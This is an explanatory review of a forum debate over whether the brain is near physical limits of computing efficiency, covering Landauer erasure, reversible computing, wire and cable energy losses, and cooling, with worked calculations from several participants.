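Cannell called the 0.32 electronvolt figure "nonsense" and said DaemonicSigil hadn't considered how real multipliers work or how much wiring they need. A circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers by forming 64 one-bit products and adding them up, which creates many intermediate bits that a conventional circuit erases as it goes. DaemonicSigil's minimum covers only erasing the inputs, so a machine that reached it would have to be a reversible computer, which clears the intermediate bits by running its steps backward.

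Cannell estimated that the smallest digital multiplier needs about 10,000 transistors and 100,000 short segments of wire. We can use these counts to calculate how much energy each assumption adds. We assume that every part switches once per multiplication, which overstates the totals somewhat.

| Machine | Energy per 8-bit multiplication |
|---|---|
| Reversible logic, erasing only the sixteen input bits | 0.3 eV |
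| Ordinary logic, losing 0.018 eV per transistor and nothing in the wires | 180 eV |
| Ordinary logic, losing 1 eV per transistor and nothing in the wires | 10,000 eV |
| Ordinary logic, losing 1 eV per transistor and per wire segment | 110,000 eV |
| Analogue, with 65,536 carriers at 0.1 eV | 6,600 eV |

The argument about reliable erasure changes the energy figure here by a factor of 55, reversing the intermediate steps changes it by a factor of about 600, and the wires change it by a factor of 11. Cannell's transistor count may be a little high, since a textbook multiplier made of 64 AND gates and 56 adders needs about 2,000 transistors. Using that count would divide the digital figures for ordinary logic by five, but the conventional multiplier with wires would still use more energy than the analogue one.

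The table supports Cannell's view that an analogue device is a sensible choice for a conventional machine at around 8 bits. It also shows that ordinary logic could use nearly 40 times less energy than the analogue device, if the machine could recover its signal energy and avoid losses in the wires. Real chips use far more energy than any of these minimums. The GPU that Cannell used for comparison draws 300 watts and performs 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, which works out to nearly 2 million electronvolts per operation, though some of that energy goes to other work.

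Sarpeshkar concluded in 1998 that the most efficient computer would combine analogue and digital methods, spreading its information over many wires with moderate precision on each. By Cannell's formula, one 8-bit analogue quantity takes 65,536 carriers, while two 4-bit quantities can hold the same number with 512 in total. Multiplying with the pieces and combining the results takes extra steps, so some of the saving is lost. But the minimum for 8 bits on a single analogue signal isn't the minimum for 8-bit arithmetic, even on conventional hardware. Sarpeshkar thought the brain probably computes in this mixed way, and that this is one reason it is efficient.

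DaemonicSigil's minimum of 0.32 electronvolts per multiplication can be used to check Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. At that minimum, the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second that Cannell attributes to the brain would take 5 to 50 millionths of a watt. The brain uses ten watts, which is 200,000 to 2 million times as much. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore in the right range if the brain is compared with an ideal reversible machine doing those multiplications.

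### Thermodynamic limits and conventional computers

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what Cannell could properly call a thermodynamic limit. DaemonicSigil wrote that people who know some physics treat an argument from thermodynamics as nearly a mathematical proof. Cannell's claim seemed to have that kind of support, but his arguments relied partly on engineering judgements about optical and superconducting parts. DaemonicSigil argued that even if no one could ever build a more efficient computer than the brain, this would be because the practical limits were much tighter than the thermodynamic ones.

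He called the argument a motte and bailey, a forum term for making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. Cannell made his concession about the word "conventional" in reply to another commenter, who explained that the word mattered because saying the brain is near the limits unless someone makes progress on reversible computing is far less impressive than saying it is near the thermodynamic limits of computation.

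Cannell replied that the original post specified conventional computers several times, and that it was tedious to repeat the qualification every time he wrote "computer". The omission mattered most in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, where he accused Yudkowsky of not understanding the Landauer limit. DaemonicSigil thought a few extra words there would have been enough. The conclusion about energy in *Brain Efficiency* also omits the qualification, placing the brain near "fundamental thermodynamic/energy efficiency limits" without mentioning conventional machines.

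One participant, who had questioned Cannell at length, doubted that this was deliberate. He thought Cannell had presented many arguments against many of Yudkowsky's claims together, though some were much better developed than others. Readers then disputed all of them at once, and the clarifications ended up deep in the comments. He suggested that Cannell publish the efficiency argument separately and state exactly which scenario it was meant to refute.

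Cannell believed the weaker claim was enough, because the AI in the scenario he was attacking would have only conventional hardware. If Yudkowsky's argument depended on reversible or quantum computers arriving in time, Cannell said, that would be a weakness in the argument.

Cannell also argued that the millionfold saving he had ruled out for conventional computers would require a machine that reversed almost all of its steps. Wiring accounts for about 90 per cent of the energy in his model, so even eliminating all the losses in the wires would make a computer only about ten times more efficient.

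This is a good reply to the scenario of an overnight takeover that depends on better hardware. It is less useful over longer periods, because Cannell has to estimate how soon a very capable AI could develop reversible machines, and he can't derive that from thermodynamics. A commenter accused him of switching between what present technology allows and what future technology might. Cannell answered that he was mostly responding to people who applied his arguments about the near future to the distant future, or the reverse.

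### The state of reversible computing

Engineers can recover signal energy in an ordinary electronic circuit by charging its wires gradually, a method known as adiabatic switching. A wire behaves like a capacitor, which stores energy ½CV² when it has capacitance C and voltage V. If a circuit connects it straight to a supply at the full voltage, the wire's resistance turns an equal amount of energy into heat. If the supply instead raises its voltage steadily over a time t, much longer than the wire's natural charging time RC (its resistance multiplied by its capacitance), the heat is only about

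(RC/t) × CV².

When t is 200 times RC, the loss falls to 1 per cent of the usual amount. The wire still reaches the full voltage, so the signal is just as reliable. The supply can then lower its voltage gradually and recover most of the stored energy. Engineers can build circuits that work this way, which illustrates DaemonicSigil's distinction between holding a bit and losing its energy.

Saving energy this way makes the circuit slower, and slowing it further eventually stops helping because transistors leak a little current the whole time they wait. The power supply also has to take the energy back without wasting much of it. Cannell thought most adiabatic designs failed here, since they moved erasure into parts that nobody had fully modelled. He thought the best candidates were mechanical logic and Frank's proposal for pulses that travel through a circuit without losing their energy.

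Reversible programs also need extra time or memory. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, published by the Santa Fe Institute's press, reviews several decades of papers on this trade-off, starting with Bennett's 1973 study. In Bennett's basic method, a program records every step, copies out the answer and then runs backward to clear the record. This takes about twice as many steps as the original program and enough memory to hold the whole record. Later methods use less memory because they keep only parts of the record and recompute the rest.

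Cannell thought reversible computers would be so sensitive to heat and cosmic rays that large ones would probably work well only away from Earth, perhaps far from the sun or buried on the moon. DaemonicSigil was more optimistic than Cannell about superconducting wires, since some materials already superconduct at the temperature of liquid nitrogen and a computer can be designed around a cooling system.

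Frank's assessment is the most informed in the thread, and he has more reason than most to be optimistic. He wrote that reversible computing can in theory do better than any improved method of erasure because it avoids most erasures, but that showing it to be practical will take much more work. He thought this would need many more people working on it seriously, and that AI was still a long way from doing such engineering by itself. DaemonicSigil replied that he hoped the engineering would go better than it has for nuclear fusion.

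## Whether moving a bit along a wire must cost energy

Cannell's minimum energy for the brain's wiring assumes that a signal loses energy over every nanometre it travels. This assumption matters a lot because wires account for about nine tenths of the energy in his model of a computer. Byrnes thought that physics required no such loss. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he pointed out that all the digital information on Earth travels round the sun every year using practically no energy. Cannell's claim was only about ordinary wires and nerve fibres, which he thought had to lose energy because of how they carry signals.

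### The tile model

In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell described two kinds of tile, the nanometre-sized elements that make up a wire in his model. A copy tile has a one-bit memory. Each new bit overwrites the old one and becomes the tile's output, and the tile must release heat because overwriting erases the old bit. A move tile passes the bit along without overwriting anything, and in principle loses no energy.

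He thought that noise forces real wires to use copy tiles. Heat disturbs the signal slightly at every step. A copy tile restores the signal to full strength each time, so small disturbances can't add up, whereas a move tile passes them on. Suppose that each tile flips the bit with probability α and that nothing corrects it. After n tiles, the chance that the bit is right is

½ [1 + (1 − 2α)ⁿ].

Cannell put α at 1 per cent for a bit energy of 0.1 electronvolts. At that value, the bit is right only 57 per cent of the time after a hundred tiles, which is little better than guessing. Cannell cited a paper by Siamak Taati proving that a broad class of reversible machines quickly lose all their stored information when there is noise.

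He also estimated the energy by dividing the wire into pieces. A wire must deliver about 1 electronvolt to the device at its far end for the device to read the bit reliably. If the wire is treated as two shorter wires, the first must deliver 1 electronvolt to the second, and the second must deliver 1 electronvolt to the device, which makes 2 electronvolts in total. Dividing each half again brings the total to 4. The division stops at the smallest piece that can hold a bit, which he took to be 1.23 nanometres long, the de Broglie wavelength of an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy. This gives about 130 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to the rounded 100 he gave in *Brain Efficiency*.

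Cannell thought his best evidence was the model's match with measured chip wires, which lose roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. He admitted that using the de Broglie wavelength as the tile length seemed ad hoc, but thought it made the right predictions.

### How engineers calculate the loss

Byrnes described a wire as electronics textbooks do, by three quantities per unit of length. Resistance measures how much the wire opposes a current, capacitance measures how much charge it takes to raise the wire by a volt, and inductance measures how much the wire opposes a change in current. He argued that nothing else about the electrons matters. Suppose wire A has ten times as many mobile electrons as wire B, and each behaves as if it had a tenth of the mass but travels only a hundredth as far between collisions. The two wires have the same resistance, and Byrnes said no ordinary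 electrical measurement could distinguish them. Cannell later used the distance between collisions as the tile length for thicker wires, which would make the losses in A and B differ a hundredfold.

On a chip, a transistor connects the wire either to ground, at zero volts, or to a supply at about half a volt. The wire then charges or discharges until its whole length is at the new voltage, and a transistor at the far end responds. The unwanted capacitance between the wire and the metal around it determines how much charge has to flow.

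The heat follows from the charge. A wire with capacitance C at voltage v holds a charge Cv. Raising the voltage by a small amount dv takes C dv more charge, and adding that charge at voltage v takes energy Cv dv. By the time the wire reaches the supply voltage V, it has stored

∫₀ⱽ Cv dv = ½CV².

Charging a wire of capacitance C to voltage V stores ½CV² in the wire, but the supply delivers the charge CV at the full voltage V, which takes CV². The other half of the energy turns to heat in the transistor and the wire. When the signal returns to zero, the wire drains to ground and the stored half turns to heat too. Each switch, up or down, therefore loses ½CV². The resistance affects how long the switch takes but not how much heat it produces.

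A commenter on Byrnes's post found published measurements for Intel's 14-nanometre process, in which the best wires have a capacitance of 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre. That is 150 femtofarads per millimetre. At half a volt, each switch loses

½ × 150 × 10⁻¹⁵ F × (0.5 V)² ≈ 19 × 10⁻¹⁵ J,

or 19 femtojoules per millimetre. Random data change the wire's voltage on only half of the bits, so the average is about 9 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. At 1 volt, both figures would be four times as high. Byrnes's own estimate was about 11 femtojoules, using a rounder and slightly lower capacitance. He counted CV² per switch, which is twice the loss derived above, but said that factors of two didn't matter for an estimate this rough.

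The textbook calculation gives roughly the measured losses without any tiles, and it differs from Cannell's model about what happens inside the wire. Byrnes considered a wire 100 micrometres long, with a transistor that takes 0.1 nanoseconds to raise its voltage. A signal moving at a large fraction of the speed of light crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Neighbouring points never hold different values, so no point has an old bit to overwrite and Landauer's argument doesn't apply. Byrnes compared Cannell's tiles to treating every atom in a memory cell's capacitor as a separate bit.

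Cannell replied that each section of a wire holds a different bit in the sequence, so the number of bits on a wire depends on its length. That is true of a long cable, but at a billion bits a second and half the speed of light, one bit is 15 centimetres long, and few wires on a chip are nearly that long. In a very thin wire, resistance makes the far end lag behind the near end, but the wire is still filling with a single bit.

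The argument from cutting the wire fails for the same reason. If a whole wire holds 1 electronvolt, each half holds half an electronvolt, and the two halves stay at the same voltage because they are connected. Noise would have to shift the charge on the whole wire to corrupt the bit, so the halves don't each need a full electronvolt.

spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, objected that Landauer heat is separate from the ordinary heat of a current and would have to be added to it. If the two were as close in size as Cannell's figures implied, wires would run about twice as hot as the textbook equations predict, and engineers would have noticed long ago. Cannell said that he was not predicting any extra heat and that his model agreed with the known equations. But the equations put the loss at ½CV², which falls as the voltage falls. If the tiles are only another way of describing that loss, they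 can't set a minimum that the equations lack.

### Why the two calculations agree

Byrnes attributed the high losses in chips to a mismatch between wires and transistors, an idea he credited to Berkeley professor Eli Yablonovitch. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, which the supply voltage raises or lowers. Some electrons always have enough heat energy to get over the barrier. At room temperature, cutting this leakage tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts, so half a volt can cut it by a factor of at most about 200 million. Chips need roughly half a volt to turn their transistors properly on and off.

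A wire needs much less. Byrnes estimated the voltage needed to send a signal well above a wire's thermal noise as

20 × √(kTZf),

where f is the range of frequencies in use and Z is the wire's impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a signal travelling along it. With a frequency range of 3 gigahertz and an impedance of 100 ohms, the result is 0.7 millivolts. Chips run their wires at the transistors' voltage, about 700 times higher, because that is the easy way to build them. The loss rises with the square of the voltage, so this wastes about half a million times as much energy as the wire itself requires.

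The same reasoning suggests why Cannell's model gives roughly the right answer for chips. At half a volt, a millimetre of Intel's wire holds about 470,000 extra electrons, or one every 2 nanometres, and each switch loses about 0.12 electronvolts per nanometre. Cannell assumed one electron of 0.1 to 1 electronvolts every nanometre or so. Heat determines the energy in both cases, because a transistor's barrier and the energy of a reliable bit must both be many times kT. The similar spacing is a coincidence that depends on the voltage. At a tenth of the voltage, the same wire would hold a tenth of the charge and lose a hundredth of the energy.

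Cannell found the match harder to dismiss. He asked Byrnes why an entire industry had failed to build wires that lost far less energy if such wires were possible. Byrnes answered that engineers have to design wires and transistors together, and nobody has a cheap switch that works at a millivolt. Erdil had distrusted the tile model from the start, but at first he thought the match was too close to be a coincidence. He suspected that the physics might involve some other length of around a nanometre.

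The match also became less impressive as Cannell extended the model. He allowed bit energies from the Landauer limit of 0.018 electronvolts, for signals with elaborate error correction, up to about 1 electronvolt. He first set the tile length at about 1 nanometre, then later proposed using the average distance an electron travels between collisions, about 40 nanometres in copper. Across those ranges, the model can give any value from 0.07 to 160 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which would cover almost any working wire.

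### Lower voltages and light

Two kinds of solution would let chips use low-voltage wires. One is to put a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor, so that a signal of about a millivolt arrives as half a volt. Byrnes mentioned an IBM design in which one block of piezoelectric material, which changes shape under a voltage, squeezes another block that turns the pressure into a higher voltage. IBM seems to have abandoned it. The other is a switch that works at very low voltage, such as a small mechanical arm carrying a thousand electron charges. The force on the arm would be a thousand times the force on one electron at the same voltage, so a much smaller voltage could move it reliably, but prototypes tended to stick. Researchers had also tried transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling, but Byrnes wasn't sure that they could get below the 60-millivolt limit even in theory.

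The US National Science Foundation gave Yablonovitch's centre 50 million dollars over ten years to work on these problems. Byrnes took this as evidence that many physicists had examined the idea and found no fundamental error. It's weaker evidence that anyone can build such chips. Byrnes was not "holding [his] breath", because a working laboratory device still has to be cheap, reliable and compatible with everything else in a chip factory. Cannell predicted that all of these approaches would either fail or turn out to be reversible mechanisms, with the disadvantages he expected of such mechanisms.

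Engineers have already used a milder version of the idea called low-swing signalling, in which the wire's voltage changes by only part of the supply voltage and a circuit at the far end restores the signal. The 2013 circuit that Cannell cited worked this way and used 40.4 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. That is more than the 19 calculated above for an ordinary wire at half a volt, partly because the circuit was three chip generations older and partly because its figure includes the repeaters that kept the signal going. Cannell thought such circuits were worth their extra complexity mainly on long connections.

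Optical links avoid the loss per millimetre but use energy to convert signals at each end. The link Cannell described in 2022 used 5,000 femtojoules per bit. Compared with a wire that loses 19 femtojoules per millimetre, it would save energy only beyond about 26 centimetres, which is wider than most chips. In 2023 Byrnes knew of no plan for optical links that could replace even 90 per cent of the wire length on a chip, and he and Cannell agreed on this.

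### Testing the claim on a cable

Cannell told Byrnes what would change his mind. He would update immediately if someone found an ordinary room-temperature wire that carried information using clearly less than 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, which is 2 femtojoules per millimetre. Byrnes proposed sending 40 billion bits a second through a 30-metre Ethernet cable, coiling most of it inside an insulated box and measuring the heat. At Cannell's threshold the cable would give off

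40 × 10⁹ bits per second × 30,000 mm × 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ J = 2.4 watts.

Nobody in the thread tested this experimentally, but Byrnes calculated from the voltages such cables use that the input signal carried only about 0.05 watts. The cable therefore could not turn more than that into heat.

In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser credits Erdil with first suggesting that someone calculate the heat loss of a cable that would break Cannell's limit. Erdil had raised the Ethernet example but doubted it would work, because he expected something to go wrong if anyone tried to beat the limit by many orders of magnitude.

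Cannell concluded from manufacturers' figures that real cables used about 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. One of his examples, a 15-metre cable, used half a watt to carry 40 billion bits a second. That is 0.8 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than half of his own threshold, although he warned that the cable might not reach full speed at that length. spxtr replied that these cables have powered electronics at each end and that manufacturers often give only an upper limit on their power. The loss in the wire itself could therefore be much lower.

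spxtr then worked out the loss for LDF5-50A, a rigid coaxial cable, which has a central conductor inside a metal tube. At 5 gigahertz it weakens a signal by 10.9 decibels over 100 metres. Ten decibels is a factor of ten, so roughly a tenth of the power gets through. If 1 watt goes in, spxtr calculated, 94 milliwatts come out and 906 milliwatts turn to heat. (A loss of 10.9 decibels would actually leave 81 milliwatts, but the difference hardly affects the result.)

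The number of bits the cable can carry follows from a theorem of Claude Shannon and Ralph Hartley. The most information that a channel can carry without errors is

B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second, where B is the range of frequencies, S the power of the received signal and N the power of the noise. spxtr took B to be 5 gigahertz and assumed that all the noise was thermal. It then has a power of kTB, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts at the cable's maximum temperature of 100 degrees Celsius. The signal is nearly four billion times stronger, so the capacity is about 160 billion bits a second. The heat per bit per millimetre is

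0.906 W ÷ (160 × 10⁹ bits per second × 100,000 mm) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ J,

or about 0.06 femtojoules, which spxtr rounded down to 0.05. That is nearly 200 times below the 10 femtojoules at the bottom of Cannell's range, and about 35 times below the threshold at which he said he would update.

Shannon's formula gives the cable's theoretical maximum capacity, which real equipment doesn't reach. But if the cable carried only a tenth as many bits, the loss would still be 0.6 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Ten or a hundred times as much noise raises spxtr's result only to 0.07. Input power matters more, because capacity grows slowly as power rises. At 300 watts the cable would lose around 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

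Ordinary circuit boards give a similar result. Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* calculates that a 1-volt signal delivers 10 milliwatts to a 100-ohm line. At the journal's example speed of 112 billion bits per second, that is 89 femtojoules per bit. The line can't turn more energy to heat than it receives, so any line longer than about 4.5 centimetres would lose less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

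DaemonicSigil explained why no cost per nanometre appears in these calculations. If a signal arrives with power S over a frequency range B, the energy per bit at full capacity is

kT × x / log₂(1 + x), where x = S/(kTB).

The energy needed per bit falls towards kT ln 2, the Landauer energy, as the signal gets weaker. A lossless line would therefore need only that much per bit, however long it was. Real lines weaken the signal, so the energy does depend on distance, specifically on how far a signal travels before it needs amplifying. For a typical cable that loses 10 decibels in 100 feet, he allowed 100 kT per bit, including an inefficient amplifier. That is 1 kT per foot, whereas Cannell's model would require about 1 kT every few nanometres.

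Erdil found spxtr's calculation "fairly convincing", subject to Cannell's reply, and said it should have come first. He also calculated that as the input power approaches zero, the loss falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 0.2 electronvolts per bit over the whole 100 metres, although the bits would then arrive extremely slowly.

Cannell objected that spxtr had treated the signal like a steady current. He argued that a changing signal has to accelerate the electrons again for every bit, and that their collisions then turn that energy into heat. He estimated this loss at about 10⁻²³ joules per bit per nanometre and guessed that other losses would multiply it by a hundred, giving 1 femtojoule per bit per millimetre. But spxtr's figure for how much the signal weakens was for a changing signal, at 5 gigahertz, so it already included the energy the moving electrons lose.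 DaemonicSigil added that electrons are so light that their energy of motion hardly matters. Cannell's stronger point was that actual cable equipment still used a few orders of magnitude more energy than spxtr had calculated. As spxtr replied, that may well be because the equipment is designed to be cheap and convenient, and it doesn't show that the wire needed the energy.

### Whether a thick cable says anything about tiny wires

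Cannell could fairly say that his post was about tiny wires. The LDF5-50A cable is nearly 3 centimetres thick, and the brain's billion metres of fibre would fill about 600,000 cubic metres if made of it. He noted that coaxial cables, like optical links, also need large devices to send and receive signals. But the cable is a counterexample to his broader claim in the thread that no ordinary wire could use less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

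Byrnes had offered an example at the scale Cannell cared about. It was a coaxial wire with a vacuum between the inner conductor and the outer one, which is ten times as wide. To send a bit, one raises or lowers the inner conductor by 10 millivolts. The energy for a length L is

½CV² = πε₀V²L / ln 10,

where ε₀ is a constant of nature that sets the strength of electric fields in a vacuum. This comes to 0.0012 femtojoules per millimetre. Going all the way from −10 to +10 millivolts takes four times as much, which is still about 17,000 times below the 81 femtojoules that Cannell had calculated for a thin wire. The formula contains the ratio of the two widths but not the widths themselves, so in theory the energy is the same for a wire 1 nanometre thick as for one a centimetre thick.

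Cannell thought 10 millivolts was unrealistic for a nanowire, because a reliable bit at that voltage takes about a hundred electrons. But a millimetre of Byrnes's wire would hold about 1,500 extra electrons and store 7.5 electronvolts, more than Cannell himself required for a reliable bit. Random thermal voltage on the wire would be about 0.4 millivolts, far too little to hide the signal.

Making a wire thinner slows it down. With the resistance of ordinary copper, a wire 1 nanometre thick and 1 millimetre long would take around half a microsecond to charge, so it could send only a few million bits a second. Real wires that thin have even higher resistance. This supports Cannell's view that engineers have to trade energy against size and speed, although such a wire would be fast enough for a brain that sends 10 bits a second along each fibre.

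Byrnes's wire also stops working if it is too short. One micrometre of it would store only 0.0075 electronvolts, less than a third of kT, and noise would swamp the bit. Byrnes allowed in a footnote that a reliable link might have to lose up to 20 kT per bit, about half an electronvolt, whatever its length. If we treat that as the minimum, we can calculate how much room for improvement there is in a wire like Intel's:

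| Length of wire | Heat per switch at half a volt | Compared with 20 kT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nanometres | 0.6 eV | about the same |
| 100 nanometres | 12 eV | 23 times |
| 1 micrometre | 120 eV | 230 times |
| 100 micrometres | 12,000 eV | 23,000 times |
| 1 millimetre | 120,000 eV | 230,000 times |

The figures for the shortest wires are rough because their capacitance depends heavily on what is at each end. But Cannell's estimate makes sense for a connection a few nanometres long, where the wire and the switch are about the same size. A 1-micrometre wire could in principle be a couple of hundred times more efficient, and a 1-millimetre wire a couple of hundred thousand times.

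This is close to what Cannell's main source for the tiles describes. A commenter on Byrnes's post traced the model through the papers of Cavin and Zhirnov. They describe a processor whose switches are as small and tightly packed as possible, and each switch has to pass its result to about four others. The electrons spread out along the short wires between switches, so more are needed to ensure that every receiving switch detects one. The energy needed happens to be roughly the same for a tile of wire as for a tile of switch. For long wires, the commenter said, Cavin and Zhirnov use the ordinary formula with capacitance and voltage. Cannell had applied their simplification for the shortest wires to wires of every length.

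### What Cannell conceded

In the thread, Cannell eventually wrote that he had no strong fundamental reason why a wave travelling down a wire couldn't carry a signal reversibly, though he thought it would then be simpler to use light. Replying to Byrnes's post in June 2023, he regretted having used the word "fundamental" for the energy of a wire. He had meant a trade-off between energy, size and other qualities for wires that lose all their signal energy, and he said larger wires could fairly easily do better. He also thought hypothetical carbon nanotube wires might lose only about 0.1 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, though they would be slower than copper. The sentence in *Brain Efficiency* now refers to the "baseline irreversible" energy of a tiny wire, a qualification missing from the version he quoted in his reply.

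He still believed that the trade-off was unavoidable, because biology and engineering had arrived at similar energy losses. By his estimates, the thinnest nerve fibres lose around 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre and fibres with insulating sheaths lose about 5, while chip wires and communication cables fall in much the same range. He also gave the example of kinesin, a protein that drags loads along tracks inside cells and uses about one molecule of ATP every few nanometres.

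The tile model suits nerve fibres better than metal wires. A nerve fibre regenerates its signal by opening new ion channels along the membrane, so something like copying happens at each stage. This supports Cannell's estimate as a description of signalling with ions. It doesn't establish the minimum energy another kind of wire would need to carry the same information, which depends largely on how thick and how slow the wires can be.

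## Heat, size and speed as limits on a brain-like computer

If fibres lose energy over every nanometre, a smaller brain would save power because its fibres would be shorter. Cannell accepted this in *Brain Efficiency*, where he estimated that the brain is 10 to 100 times wider than a computer of equal power needs to be. He argued that the brain has to be that large to get rid of its heat, and that energy also explains why it is so slow. Critics objected to both arguments that engineers can cool a machine in ways that would kill a person.

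### How small a brain could be

Cannell estimated the volume of the essential parts if they were molecules packed solid. He reckoned that an 8-bit synapse needs about 100,000 charge carriers and therefore about 100,000 molecules, each roughly a nanometre across. He assumed that one in ten of the brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses is that large, which gives 2 × 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres. The brain's 10¹⁸ nanometres of fibre would add about 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres if it were one nanometre thick.

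All of this would fit in a cube about 1.5 millimetres wide. The brain's 1,000 cubic centimetres would fill a cube 10 centimetres wide, about 70 times wider. Cannell put this ratio at no more than 100 and thought 10 more likely, because fibres that carry signals quickly over long distances have to be thick. His estimate leaves no room for cooling or for the machinery that keeps cells alive.

### The black-body calculation

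A shrunken brain has less surface through which to lose heat. To show how much this matters, Cannell treated the brain as a black body, an object that loses heat only by radiating it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives its temperature as

T = (M/σ)^(1/4),

where M is the power radiated per square metre and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. Cannell spread ten watts over 0.01 square metres, which is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as bright sunshine delivers. The formula then gives 364 kelvin, or 91 degrees Celsius. Cannell called this hot enough to boil the blood, which is a slight exaggeration.

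If the brain were a tenth as wide and still used ten watts, its surface area would shrink a hundredfold and its temperature would rise by a factor of 100^(1/4), about 3.2, to roughly 1,150 kelvin. At a hundredth of the width, it would be about 3,600 kelvin. Cannell's figures are slightly higher, at 1,180 and 3,750 kelvin.

The area Cannell used, one face of a 10-centimetre cube, is too small for a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres. A sphere of that volume has a surface of 0.048 square metres, and with that area the formula gives 246 kelvin, which is below freezing. The formula also leaves out the heat that a warm room radiates back to the brain. With both corrections, the temperature is about 56 degrees Celsius, so an uncooled brain would still overheat, though by less than Cannell calculated.

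### Cooling with a fluid

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that radiation has almost nothing to do with the temperature of real computers. Blood cools the brain, and a metal heatsink and moving air cool a chip. Cannell's own figures support Wentworth here. A 2021 GPU gave off nearly a million watts per square metre. The black-body formula would put its surface at about 2,000 kelvin, but working GPUs stay below about 100 degrees Celsius. A brain shrunk tenfold would give off a tenth as much heat per square metre as that GPU.

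Wentworth proposed using the law of conduction instead, in which the flow of heat is proportional to how steeply the temperature changes with distance. Let R be the width of the brain, T its temperature and T₀ the temperature of the coolant. In Cannell's model each nanometre of wire loses some multiple of kT, and a narrower brain has shorter wires, so its power is proportional to TR. The surface area is proportional to R², so each square metre has to pass heat in proportion to T/R. In a narrower brain the heat also has less distance to cover, so conduction can carry heat in proportion to (T − T₀)/R. Therefore

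C₁T/R = C₂(T − T₀)/R,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. R cancels out, so a smaller brain would be no hotter than a large one. Wentworth had some doubt about this result, mainly because he wasn't sure that the temperature would really change more steeply in a smaller brain.

Cannell replied that shrinking the brain reduces only the power used by the wiring, while the synapses use as much as before and soon account for most of the heat. He added that a given amount of coolant can absorb a limited amount of heat, and that less coolant can get in through a smaller surface.

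Wentworth cited evidence that the brain is at most about 2.5 degrees warmer than its blood. The table shows what that difference would become in a brain a tenth as wide, which gives an estimate of how much these disagreements matter. Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget suggests that the second row is more accurate.

| Where the power goes | Temperature changes more steeply in a smaller brain | It does not |
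|---|---|---|
| All to wiring | 2.5 degrees | 25 degrees |
| Half to wiring, half to synapses | 14 degrees | 140 degrees |

Cannell is right that shrinking has drawbacks, and 14 degrees above normal blood temperature would kill nerve cells. A machine can tolerate much higher temperatures, and its coolant can be much colder than blood. Wentworth suggested liquid nitrogen, which is about 230 degrees colder than the body, cold enough for even the worst case in the table.

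Cannell explained that his temperatures were for an object in a vacuum with no cooling, and he had meant them only as a starting point. He agreed that the brain is nowhere near the technological limits of cooling, but said that pumping coolant takes energy and the brain has little to spare. He also said that the relation between temperature and size was "not one of the more core claims", so correcting it probably wouldn't change his conclusion much.

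### Limits that apply only to living brains

One participant in the thread suggested a reading of Cannell's argument that both sides could nearly accept. Evolution could perhaps have made the brain smaller, but cooling uses a lot of an animal's resources, so the brain's size isn't evidence that evolution optimized it poorly. Wentworth tentatively agreed but thought that on this reading the argument had very little to do with AI. If even one limit is severe for brains and easy for engineers to get round, he wrote, an AI might dramatically outperform the brain.

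The participant answered that if evolution had wasted space, they would have expected it to waste other things too, and would have thought a fast takeoff more likely. This is a reasonable but indirect use of Cannell's finding. Wentworth doubted that Yudkowsky believed evolution was wasteful in that sense. He thought engineers could beat evolution mainly because they work under different constraints: they have plenty of energy, they don't have to build everything out of cells, and nothing they make has to fit through a birth canal.

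Cannell agreed with part of this. He wrote that human technology beats biology because it doesn't have to build itself out of common local materials, and that the gain is mostly very high energy density, which is useful in engines and fast processors. He doubted that larger skulls would have helped much, since whales and elephants face few limits on size and their brains stopped growing at a similar number of neurons.

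His argument does apply to the density of machines. The number of parts in a solid block grows with the cube of its width, but the surface that sheds their heat grows only with the square. Engineers therefore make fast logic chips flat and mostly reserve stacking for memory, which uses less power. Even a flat chip could overheat if it ran all the transistors that Cannell expected future chips to hold, so engineers would have to leave many switched off. An AI could avoid this limit by spreading its hardware over more space.

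### Why refrigeration does not beat the Landauer limit

The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is lower at lower temperatures, but a computer in a warm room can't beat it by running cold, because the heat from each erasure still has to end up in the room. DaemonicSigil's post and Cook's *All you need is Tofolli gates* (2026) both take T to be the temperature of the environment.

Suppose that a computer runs in liquid nitrogen at 77 kelvin, in a room at 300 kelvin. Erasing a bit releases at least 0.0046 electronvolts inside the cold box. The second law requires a refrigerator that moves heat Q from a cold place at T₁ to a warm one at T₂ to use work of at least

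Q × (T₂/T₁ − 1).

For these temperatures the work is 2.9 times Q, or 0.0133 electronvolts. The total is 0.0179 electronvolts, which equals the limit for a computer at 300 kelvin. The total is always kT₂ ln 2, however cold the computer is. Real refrigerators use more than this minimum. In the prize thread, Wentworth also concluded that cooling a computer uses about as much energy as running it cold saves.

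Cooling can still help an ordinary chip, because chips lose far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. The voltage needed to switch a transistor falls roughly in proportion to temperature, and the energy lost in a wire is ½CV², so cooling to 77 kelvin could in theory cut the loss fifteenfold. A perfect refrigerator would multiply the remaining energy use by 3.9, which leaves a fourfold saving. A real refrigerator would use up much of that saving.

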